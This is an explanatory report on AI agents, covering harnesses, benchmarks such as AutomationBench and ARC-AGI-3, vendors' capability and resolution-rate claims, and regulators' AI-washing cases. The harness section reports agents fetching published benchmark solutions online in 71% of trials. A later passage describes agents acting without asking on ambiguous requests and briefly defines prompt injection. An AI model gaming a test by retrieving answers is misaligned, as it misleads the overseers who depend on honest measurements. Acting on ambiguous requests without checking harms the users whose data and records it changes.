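# Claimed and Measured Capability of AI Agents on Cross-Application Automation and Security Tasks

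## Agents, benchmarks and risk registers in brief

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions in other software. Most current agents, like chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. Companies sell agents for office work, such as updating customer records, and for security work, such as investigating suspicious activity on a network. Researchers and some vendors test agents on sets of practice tasks, and the results often look worse than the performance advertised.

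### What an agent is

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers and settled on a short one: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function the model can ask other software to run, such as a search or a command that sends an email. Business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. Willison objects because software, unlike a person, cannot be held accountable for its mistakes.

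An office task from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) shows how the loop works. The benchmark tests office work and comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. In the task, the facilities team has emailed details of a fire drill. The agent must add the drill to a project in Asana, a task-tracking application, under the February heading, and then post a notice on the messaging service Slack. It must first check a spreadsheet for the company's rules on which emails to act on. Several emails in the inbox look plausible, and two fire-drill emails are newer than the correct one. However, one contains the word "DRAFT" and the other "SUPERSEDED", and the rules forbid acting on either.

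A language model cannot open an inbox, because all it does is write text. A second piece of software, the harness, therefore sits between the model and the applications. A successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. AutomationBench normally offers two: one searches a catalogue of commands that the applications accept, and the other sends a command.
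2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it might search for the command that lists emails.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model uses that result to write another call, and the cycle repeats while it lists the inbox, opens the likely emails, reads the rules and finds the February section in Asana.
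5. The model writes the calls that change something. They create the task with its name and due date, place it under February, tag it "Compliance" and post the notice on Slack.
6. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the run. The harness also ends it at a fixed limit, which is 50 steps in AutomationBench.

Earlier results, including mistakes, stay in the conversation and serve as the agent's short-term memory. If the model chooses the superseded email in step 4, it can carry out step 5 correctly and still leave the wrong task in Asana. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns that mistakes can spread and compound in this way.

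### The harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that assembles the model's input, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. Harnesses differ a good deal. The programming harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool. Claude Code, a commercial product, adds separate tools for searching and editing files, includes lengthy standing instructions, and automatically shortens the conversation when it grows too long.

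Researchers disagree about how much the differences between harnesses matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among leading models, the harness often matters more than the choice of model. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most such comparisons rest on a single run, even though an agent's results vary from run to run. They tested seven models under three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness performed best for every model.

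Liu and Han did find large effects in particular pairings. One harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with a different model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, also found that the same harness helped some models and hurt others. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A score reflects the combination of model and harness, and a small difference between two harnesses means little until someone has rerun both.

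### APIs and screens

The commands in the fire-drill example go through APIs. An API (application programming interface) lets one program read or change data in another. For example, an agent can use a command in Asana's API to create a task by supplying details such as its name and due date, without anyone having to open a window or press a button.

Other agents work through the screen, as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click at certain coordinates or some keystrokes, and the harness sends back a new screenshot. These agents can operate old or specialised software that has no usable API, but they can need many steps, each of which takes time and computing. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) contrasts a single API call with the series of menus, typing and clicks that the same job can take in a graphical user interface (GUI).

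Screen-operating agents also used to be much less successful than agents with APIs, but Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, report that the strongest agents now perform about equally well either way. In their comparison, the same model's scores through a screen and through an API were within four points of each other on each of four tasks. Those tasks involved finding a way through buildings and marking objects in 3D scans and video, so they are only indirect evidence about office software. Cost remains a reason to prefer APIs for high-volume work, and Shepard and Salimans give it as their reason for building AutomationBench around them. A buyer can therefore learn little from AutomationBench scores about applications that an agent can reach only through the screen.

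### How a benchmark turns work into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed procedure for scoring them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that cannot meet every purpose but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

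Each task consists of a request and a set of conditions for success. The agent carries out the task in an environment, meaning the applications and data it can reach. AutomationBench simulates the environment, which keeps a faulty agent away from real customers and colleagues and lets every attempt start from the same data. For the fire drill, the environment contains an inbox with the plausible emails and 30 irrelevant ones, a spreadsheet of rules, an Asana project and three Slack channels.

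A grader then decides whether the agent succeeded. Graders can be people, other language models or ordinary programs. AutomationBench uses a program that inspects the applications after the run. Among other things, it checks that the task sits under February with the right tag, that the Slack notice contains the due date, and that the agent created nothing from the draft email and posted nothing in the wrong channel. The program ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent's score on a benchmark is usually the share of tasks it passes.

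That share depends partly on chance, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, and gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of its trials. The probability that it passes three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The second number matters more to a company that needs the same job done every week. Shepard and Salimans report scores from a single run and say that the total typically varies by no more than 1% between runs. Individual tasks can still pass on one run and fail on the next while the total stays steady, as Liu and Han's reruns showed for programming.

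Benchmark makers also have to decide which tasks to publish. Outsiders can inspect public tasks and practise on them, but developers can also train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. A model trained this way can score higher than it would on unfamiliar work. To prevent this, a maker can keep some tasks unpublished as a private test set. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping questions or answers private for the same reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen.

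Liu and Han had a related problem in early runs that gave agents web access. In 71% of the trials with two model families, the agents fetched the published solution from the internet. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

AutomationBench has 600 public tasks and a somewhat larger private set, which is used for official scores. Clifton (2026) explains in *Introducing AutomationBench* that this lets model developers obtain verified results without training on the whole test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the private tasks for mistakes. Zapier also built extra difficulties into the private tasks, so public and official scores are not directly comparable.

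### Claimed, measured, attainable and deployed capability

People use "capability" for at least four quantities, and much of the confusion about agents comes from comparing one with another.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the fire-drill example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | What a vendor says its agent can do | A product page promises that the agent handles facilities requests on its own |
| Measured | What an agent achieves on a particular test, with a particular harness and definition of success | The agent passes some share of simulated requests like this one |
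| Attainable | What the same model could achieve with better tools, instructions or harness | The agent passes more of them when it has only the commands it needs |
| Deployed | What the whole system achieves at work, with live data and staff around it | The right tasks appear in the company's real Asana project, after any corrections by staff |

"The gap" here means the distance between claimed and measured capability. The other two quantities explain part of it.

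Attainable capability matters because a vendor may quote a score from its own well-tuned harness while an independent tester uses a plain one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that vendors' programming scores were 2 to 4% above the best results from open-source harnesses using same-generation models, and attributed the difference to harness choices. In April 2026, no model reached 10% on AutomationBench, a test of office work, but the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 9.6% to 14.3% when it had only the tools each task required.

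Hints had a far larger effect. When Shepard and Salimans told models which commands to use, but not which values to enter, even small models scored around 80 to 100%. This is good evidence that most of the tasks are solvable, but weaker evidence of what a company could achieve, because whoever writes such a hint has already worked out much of the job.

A low score can also result from flaws in the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers corrected the errors and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The figures do not show how much each change contributed to the rise.

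Deployed capability can be higher or lower than measured capability. It may be higher when a company gives its agents only easy work. On AutomationBench's separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. It may be lower when a benchmark leaves out the difficult parts of a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards them. Hong, Burnham and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group, and tested models on its regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning, using the standards it expects of people. In October 2026 the two best models scored 65% on average, which is still a measured figure but one much closer to daily work.

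Companies often do not know their agents' success rate in deployment. Monitoring an agent in use reveals problems that tests miss, but as Anthropic observes, live tasks have no reference answers to check the results against. A company's records can therefore show a task as completed when the agent filed the wrong fire drill record and nobody noticed.

### Risk registers

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks. Each entry typically records a likelihood, an impact, the controls in place and an owner. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), describes the register as the document that carries risk information to the people who decide how to respond. Once an organisation relies on an agent, the chance that the agent gets the work wrong is one of the organisation's risks, so a capability figure can enter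 the register. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) treats testing as a source of evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while keeping harm low. A measured failure rate can inform the likelihood in an entry if the test resembles the work. An organisation that relies on the vendor's claim instead may set that likelihood too low.

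## What vendors claim for AI agents

A capability claim is a statement that a product can do a certain kind of work, often with a figure for how well or how independently it works. Vendors make these claims on product pages, in launch announcements and in presentations to investors. To check a claim, a buyer needs to know which cases the vendor counted (the denominator), how difficult they were, how much people helped, and when the vendor measured performance. Every claim below leaves out at least one of these details.

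### Four kinds of claim

The simplest kind of claim is a benchmark score, which is true if the product earned that score on that test. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and "saturates" means that the model has almost no room left to improve on them. OpenAI mentions the harness, the software used to run the model on the test, only in a footnote.

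Customer-service vendors tend to advertise a resolution rate, meaning the share of cases the agent settles without a human. The software company Intercom reports rates "averaging 76% across 12,000+ customers" on the website for Fin, its customer-service agent. The page has no definition of "resolved" and no breakdown of cases by difficulty.

Claims about hours or staff saved compare the agent with the people who would otherwise have done the work. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers, states that Fin "saved over 1,700 hours in the first month" at Anthropic. It does not give the month, the number of conversations, or the time staff used to spend on each. Anthropic, which has supplied models for Fin, gives more detail about another customer, the software company Synthesia, where it says Fin resolved over 6,000 conversations and saved over 1,300 hours within six months.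 That comes to about 13 minutes per conversation, if all the savings came from those conversations. The claim is true only if staff would have needed that long, and a full account would subtract the time they now spend maintaining the agent and correcting its mistakes.

Some vendors claim full autonomy for their agents. Intercom says that "Fin can resolve every customer issue, no matter how complex" on the same page that gives the 76% average. It also advertises that Fin "hands off to your human team effortlessly", which would be unnecessary if Fin resolved every issue. Labels such as "AI employee" and "autonomous SOC" (security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) imply similar autonomy. Such claims are true only if the agent can do the whole job, including the rare and difficult parts, with nobody checking its work.

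### How a true resolution rate can mislead

Fin's 76% may well be accurate by Intercom's own definition. According to its billing help page, *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer answers Fin with something like "Ok thanks" (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an assumed resolution).

Assumed resolutions include both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up. Intercom removes a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation, which catches some of the failures. However, a poster on Intercom's customer forum pointed out that this misses anyone who emails the support address three days later instead (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, 2026).

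Intercom still records a resolution if a staff member joins after Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more help. Intercom got this wrong at a customer event and corrected the mistake in another forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

A company can also send complaints or billing disputes straight to its staff, which excludes them from the agent's resolution rate. Fin's guide reports that at one customer, Lightspeed, Fin took part in 99% of conversations and resolved 65 to 72%. Intercom does not publish a participation figure alongside the 76% average.

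These details can matter a lot. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests in a month and sends 400 straight to staff. The agent takes the other 600, of which 400 are simple and 200 are harder. It gets credit for resolving 456 requests, 360 simple and 96 harder. But in 60 of those cases, the customer had given up or phoned instead.

| What the company wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
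| Share of the agent's conversations that count as resolved | 456 ÷ 600 | 76% |
| Share of its harder conversations that count as resolved | 96 ÷ 200 | 48% |
| Share of all requests that count as resolved | 456 ÷ 1,000 | 46% |
| Share of all requests that the agent actually solved | 396 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 76%. A manager who cut the support team by 76% would soon regret it.

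Fin's guide warns buyers about most of these problems in other vendors' figures. It notes that an agent that resolves 85% of password resets is doing a different job from one that resolves 65% of everything. It recommends asking what share of "resolved" conversations the same customers reopen within 24 hours, and calls this rate the best single indicator of quality. Neither the guide nor Fin's product page gives Fin's own reopening rate.

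A buyer also cannot safely compare one vendor's rate with another's, because vendors define resolution differently. Atlassian excludes any conversation that ends in a handoff to a person and uses a language model to judge whether the agent resolved the rest (*About customer service agent resolutions*). My AskAI's *What is Autonomous Resolution*, a competitor's survey of definitions, describes one vendor that waits to see whether a case stays closed for 72 hours and another, Gorgias, that counts a customer's silence as success. It also quotes a newer Fin definition under which a planned handoff to a human can count as a successful "outcome". Intercom does not state whether such handoffs count toward the 76%.

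Fin's published average rate has risen over time, so it should be quoted with a date. Anthropic's page gives 51%, a later post by Intercom gives 67% across more than 7,000 teams, and the current figure is 76%. The improvement is probably real, but Intercom's accounts of it conflict. Fin's product page puts the increase at 1% a month, while Intercom's guide puts it at about 11% a month since launch, starting from 23%. Growth of 11% a month would have taken Fin from 23% to 76% in about a year, but Fin has been on sale for three years.

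Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* goes further and describes 76% as the average "out of the box" rate. Existing customers have had time to add documents, write procedures and fix recurring problems, so a new customer is unlikely to match their average on the first day. Anthropic, an experienced developer of language models, gets 58%.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

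Benchmark scores seem more reliable than resolution rates because someone other than the vendor usually writes the test. ARC-AGI-3, for example, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. The agent plays turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*).

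ARC Prize tested Astra under two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself and must choose what to keep in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work.

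| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. OpenAI quotes 99.9% because it reports the highest score at any effort level, but it could have made nearly the same claim from any score in the right-hand column.

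Both scores are genuine. Astra scored 62.7% with the same basic setup as its competitors and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features switched on. The higher score is relevant to developers who plan to use those features. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* agrees that OpenAI hid nothing, since any developer can use the same features.

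OpenAI's results table lists Astra's 99.9%, which comes from the adapter runs, beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested under the Standard harness. TNW repeated this comparison in its launch coverage but later identified 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels also comes from the adapter runs, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't say so.

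At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games it uses have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The same OpenAI announcement lists Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office work and so is closer to what most buyers need.

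Published scores can also change after a launch. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. For example, Astra's score on an internal test of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies AI training data, considered late changes routine but suggested that companies explain them. A buyer who copies a score into a procurement document should therefore record the date and harness with it.

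### What regulators have treated as deceptive

Lawyers call unfounded claims about AI products "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, according to the consultancy StoneTurn. In January 2025 it charged a formerly Nasdaq-listed company whose product was closer to an AI agent.

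Presto Automation made Presto Voice, which took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that in the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

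Presto had calculated its figure by counting only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. Executives knew that this could mislead people, and one complained internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC found Presto's statements materially false and misleading and ordered it to commit no further violations. It considered the company's financial condition and imposed no fine. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

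In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI, which sold a telephone sales agent along with business coaching and licences to resell the software. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes Air AI's claims that the agent could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and "do the entire job of a full time agent". The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place calls, schedule appointments or record an email address, and that customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company, but the agent hung up on people and invented answers about the houses.

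Much of the complaint concerns promised earnings and refunds, so the case is only partly about what the agent could do. The FTC announced a settlement on March 24, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026*. The proposed order bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any goods or services they sell. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay. They owe $50,000, about a quarter of 1% of the $19 million the FTC alleged they took from customers. An FTC attorney told CFO Dive that companies advertising AI products must follow the same truth-in-advertising principles as everyone else.

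Investigators could establish the important facts in both cases without running a benchmark. People were secretly doing the work at Presto, and Air AI's product allegedly failed at basic functions. Neither case shows how a regulator would treat a vendor whose agent works but completes only 40% of tasks when its advertising suggests nearly all. That vendor's customers would probably have to rely on their contracts.

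### Agent washing

Some products sold as agents are not agents. In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) popularised the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and older automation software as agents when they lack substantial agentic abilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real" and predicted that businesses would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner's announcement does not name the 130 vendors or explain how it counted them, so the number is best read as an informed opinion.

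Later surveys suggest that many buyers were cautious or disappointed. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software. Three-quarters were testing or using some form of agent, but 15% were considering, testing or deploying fully autonomous ones. That October, Gartner (2025) reported that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using vendors' agents thought the agents fell short of the promised business performance. These surveys record managers' opinions, and a disappointed manager may have bought a poor agent, set up a good one badly or expected too much.

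In May 2026, Gartner (2026) warned that vendors of supply-chain planning software were still presenting conventional automation as agentic, and that any vendor claiming fully autonomous planning before 2027 was overstating what was possible in the near term. Five months later, Moore (2026) reported Gartner's finding that only 3% of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals from AI. That figure covers AI in general, and an organisation can miss an ambitious goal and still benefit.

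In 2025, Gartner blamed the models, which it considered too immature to achieve complex business goals on their own. That part of its account is now dated, because models have improved a great deal since, as Astra's scores show. A relabeled chatbot has not necessarily improved with them, so buyers still have to find out what a product does.

### Where claims hold up and whether tests can refute them

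Vendors are often right about narrow work. Gartner's 2026 warning also recommends agents for frequent, well-defined planning tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as forecasting demand for products with stable sales. Claude Haiku 4.5's high score on AutomationBench's simple workflows is further evidence. Intercom's claim that Fin can process refunds and update accounts is also plausible, because the company using Fin first writes a procedure that specifies the steps. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, according to its help page, and earns nothing from a conversation it records as a failure. It therefore has a reason to make Fin work, but also to prefer a generous definition of "resolved".

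Few of the claims in this market are worded so that a benchmark could refute them, largely because they use the word "can". OpenAI writes that Astra "can take care of tedious tasks", including updating customer records and organising a calendar. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench does not contradict that, because "can" is true of an agent that succeeds two times in five. But readers of an advertisement are likely to understand something closer to "will reliably do".

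Outsiders cannot reproduce resolution rates without the customers' conversations, and figures for hours saved depend on an estimate of what staff would otherwise have done. It is unclear what some percentages measure. Intercom displays "99.9%" above the words "industry-low hallucination rate" in an advertisement for Fin. Since a 99.9% hallucination rate would not be low, the figure is presumably the share of output free of invented statements, but the advertisement does not specify whether it counts answers, conversations or individual facts.

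A testable claim would specify the model, the harness, the date, the set of tasks and the condition for success. Among claims about office work, OpenAI's AutomationBench figure comes closest to this standard, because Zapier defines the tasks and the scoring and can run the same model itself.

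## How AutomationBench tests work across applications

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can carry out a business request that involves several applications. Zapier first built it to choose models for its own products because, as Clifton explains, existing benchmarks did not measure whether a model could do this kind of work.

### What counts as a cross-application task

A cross-application task requires an agent to read from and write to several applications. In the fire-drill example, the agent reads Gmail and a spreadsheet and writes to Asana and Slack. Each application holds only part of the information. The same customer may appear under slightly different names in a sales database, an inbox and a spreadsheet, and the agent must work out which entries refer to that customer.

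Cross-application tasks vary in length. When Shepard and Salimans tested Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it averaged 12.6 steps per task. The tasks in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which also cross applications, average over 100 steps. Tasks within one application can also be long. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) includes calendar tasks that need up to 24 commands, all in Google Calendar.

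In a browsing task, the agent operates websites by clicking and typing. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of site, including an online shop and a discussion forum. Many tasks only require the agent to find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Some involve more than one site. In one, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on a copy of Wikipedia, plans a route on a map and writes it into a file on a site for programmers. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond the browser with 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, some of which involve several programs.

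In a single-application tool task, the agent works in one system and uses commands instead of a screen. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has the agent handle customer service for a shop or an airline, while a language model plays the customer. The agent works on the company's database and has to question the customer and apply the company's policy correctly. It receives the policy at the start, so it does not have to find it.

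AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated applications, is more similar to AutomationBench. Its tasks span applications and a program checks the result, but the agent is given the available commands and has no company rules to look up. The comparison below roughly follows Shepard and Salimans, who use τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench.

| Benchmark | Applications | Must the agent find the right commands? | Do tasks cross applications? | Are there company rules to follow? |
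|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 4 websites | No | To a limited extent | No |
| OSWorld | Real desktop programs | No | Yes | No |
| AppWorld | 9, simulated | No | Yes | No |
| τ³-bench | 4 business domains, simulated | Partly | No | Yes |
| AutomationBench | 47, simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is useful, but Shepard and Salimans chose columns that favour their own benchmark. A column for dealing with a customer would favour τ³-bench, and one for operating a screen would favour OSWorld. Shepard and Salimans also credit all five benchmarks with grading the end state, which is only partly true of WebArena. In WebArena, Zhou and colleagues also grade written answers, and some of their checks cover what happened during the task.

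### The simulated company and the agent's two tools

AutomationBench covers sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, the areas that Zapier's customers automate most. Each task starts with a fresh copy of a small fictional company, with its own customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets. The 47 applications, which include Gmail, Slack and the sales database Salesforce, have about 500 API endpoints in total. An endpoint is an address that accepts one kind of request, such as listing emails or creating a task.

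Each simulated application is backed by a small database that accepts requests in the same form as the real product. It returns long lists one page at a time, rejects requests that lack a required field, and produces the usual error codes. The agent never has to log in, so AutomationBench does not test how it handles an expired password.

The agent finds endpoints with a search tool instead of receiving a list of all 500. The tool takes keywords and returns the five endpoint descriptions that match best. It ranks them with BM25, a formula that compares words rather than meanings and gives more weight to rare words. An agent that searches for "deal" could therefore miss an endpoint whose description uses "opportunity", Salesforce's word for a deal. The tool searches only endpoint descriptions, so to look for an email the agent must first find the Gmail endpoint that lists emails.

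The agent then uses the execute tool to send a request to that endpoint. It supplies the address, a method (such as GET to read data or POST to create something) and any data the application needs. The tool returns the application's reply, which may be an error message.

An agent can make several tool calls in one step, and few agents reach the 50-step limit, so the limit is unlikely to explain most failures. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark independently in July 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 49 tool calls over 25 steps and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 over 14 (*Announcing AutomationBench-AA*, 2026).

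Shepard and Salimans give the agent standing instructions not to ask clarifying questions and to "make reasonable assumptions when needed". This makes every run comparable, because no person or simulated customer influences the result, but it also prevents the agent from asking for help when a careful employee often would.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks that, unlike AutomationBench, includes ambiguous requests where the agent should ask before acting. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent passes only if it asks which one the user means before changing anything. Across 11 models, agents acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. A good AutomationBench score doesn't show whether an agent knows when to stop and ask.

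### How Zapier made the tasks

Shepard and Salimans started with the workflows that Zapier's customers had tried to automate, along with negative feedback on Zapier's own agent product. They used only the general pattern of each workflow and invented all the names and figures. They looked for workflows that are difficult to set up, so an AutomationBench score is not an estimate of the share of all office work that an agent can do.

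The AutomationBench team grouped similar workflows and gave the patterns to three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3, to help write the tasks. The team then revised the tasks many times for realism, difficulty and variety, and made those that models solved too easily harder. They inspected samples by hand because reviewing every task would have taken too long.

Every task must require the agent to change something in at least one application, and a program must be able to check whether the change is correct. That excludes work such as writing a persuasive proposal, where success depends on a reader's opinion. Tasks can still involve some judgement if the agent records its decision in a form the program can check. For example, an agent that has to assess the urgency of a complaint might set a priority field or move the complaint to a queue.

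Many tasks also contain a company policy that overrides the obvious action. Such a policy can look like prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Shepard and Salimans did not want to penalise models for being suspicious, so they mentioned the policy in the request. In one published task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event, and the request tells the agent to consult a spreadsheet to decide which takes priority. An outside partner has emailed to insist on the Zoom meeting. Under the policy in the spreadsheet, staff must ignore such requests, so the agent should disregard the email.

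The public set has 100 tasks in each business area. The private set has 657 tasks in the current version, 1.0.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### The Meridian Corp task

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a worked example from the sales tasks. A colleague tells the agent that the company has just closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". The agent must mark the deal as won and send a win notice to the right team under the company's routing policy. It must also confirm the customer's tier (its size category) in a spreadsheet, convert currencies if necessary, and check whether the customer has open support escalations. The request lists the teams' email addresses, but the agent has to find the policy itself.

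Most of the information it needs comes with a plausible wrong alternative.

| What the agent needs | What the applications contain | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| The deal | Meridian Corp, €120,000; Meridian Solutions, $150,000; Meridian Corporation, $95,000 | Meridian Corp |
| Dollars per euro | 1.10, dated January 10; 1.30, dated January 25 | 1.30 |
| The customer's tier | Mid-Market, dated December 15; Enterprise, dated January 12 | Enterprise |
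| The team to notify | An email with the routing policy: executive team for Enterprise, head of sales for Mid-Market, small-business team for small customers | Executive team |
| Open support cases | A case marked "Critical", filed under Meridian Corp's parent account | Notify the escalation team too |

The deal is in euros and the notice must give dollars, so the agent multiplies €120,000 by the newer rate, 1.30, to get $156,000. The older rate would give $132,000.

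The support case is the easiest item to miss. The routing policy requires an extra notice to the escalation team if the customer has an open case marked "Critical" or "High". Meridian Corp's own record shows no such case, so the agent has to use the account hierarchy to identify the parent company and then search for that company's cases.

When the agent stops, the grader runs six checks on the data. Three are objectives, which are false at the start and must be made true by the agent. The other three are guardrails, which are already true and must stay true. The last column below shows what happens if the agent makes one mistake, taking the customer's tier from the December row.

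| Check | Type | Result with the December tier |
|---|---|---|
| The Meridian Corp deal has the stage "Closed Won" | Objective | Pass |
| The executive team has an email with the deal's name, $156,000 and "Enterprise" | Objective | Fail |
| The escalation team has an email with the same details | Objective | Fail |
| The head of sales has received no win notice | Guardrail | Fail |
| The small-business team has received no win notice | Guardrail | Pass |
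| The general sales team has received no win notice | Guardrail | Pass |

This agent has found the right deal, converted the price correctly, and located both the policy and the case on the parent account. But it misclassifies Meridian Corp as a Mid-Market customer, so following the policy leads it to email the head of sales instead of the executive team. It also writes "Mid-Market" in its email to the escalation team, which fails that check too. If it then sends two correct emails, both objectives pass, but the task still fails because the notice to the head of sales remains in the sent folder.

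Other mistakes do less damage to the data but have the same effect on the score. An agent that overlooks the parent account but gets everything else right passes five of the six checks and fails the task. Zapier's official measure is strict completion, which counts a task as complete only if every check passes. Shepard and Salimans justify this by saying that businesses do not want partially completed workflows. Zapier also calculates the share of checks passed, but only to diagnose failures and train models.

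Strict completion is hard because most tasks have many checks. Artificial Analysis counted nearly 12,000 checks across the 657 private tasks, or about 18 per task. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 18 independent checks, it would complete about 40% of tasks (0.95¹⁸). This is only a rough guide to how small errors add up, because real checks are not independent. The tier mistake, for example, causes three checks to fail at once.

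### Why the grader looks only at the end state

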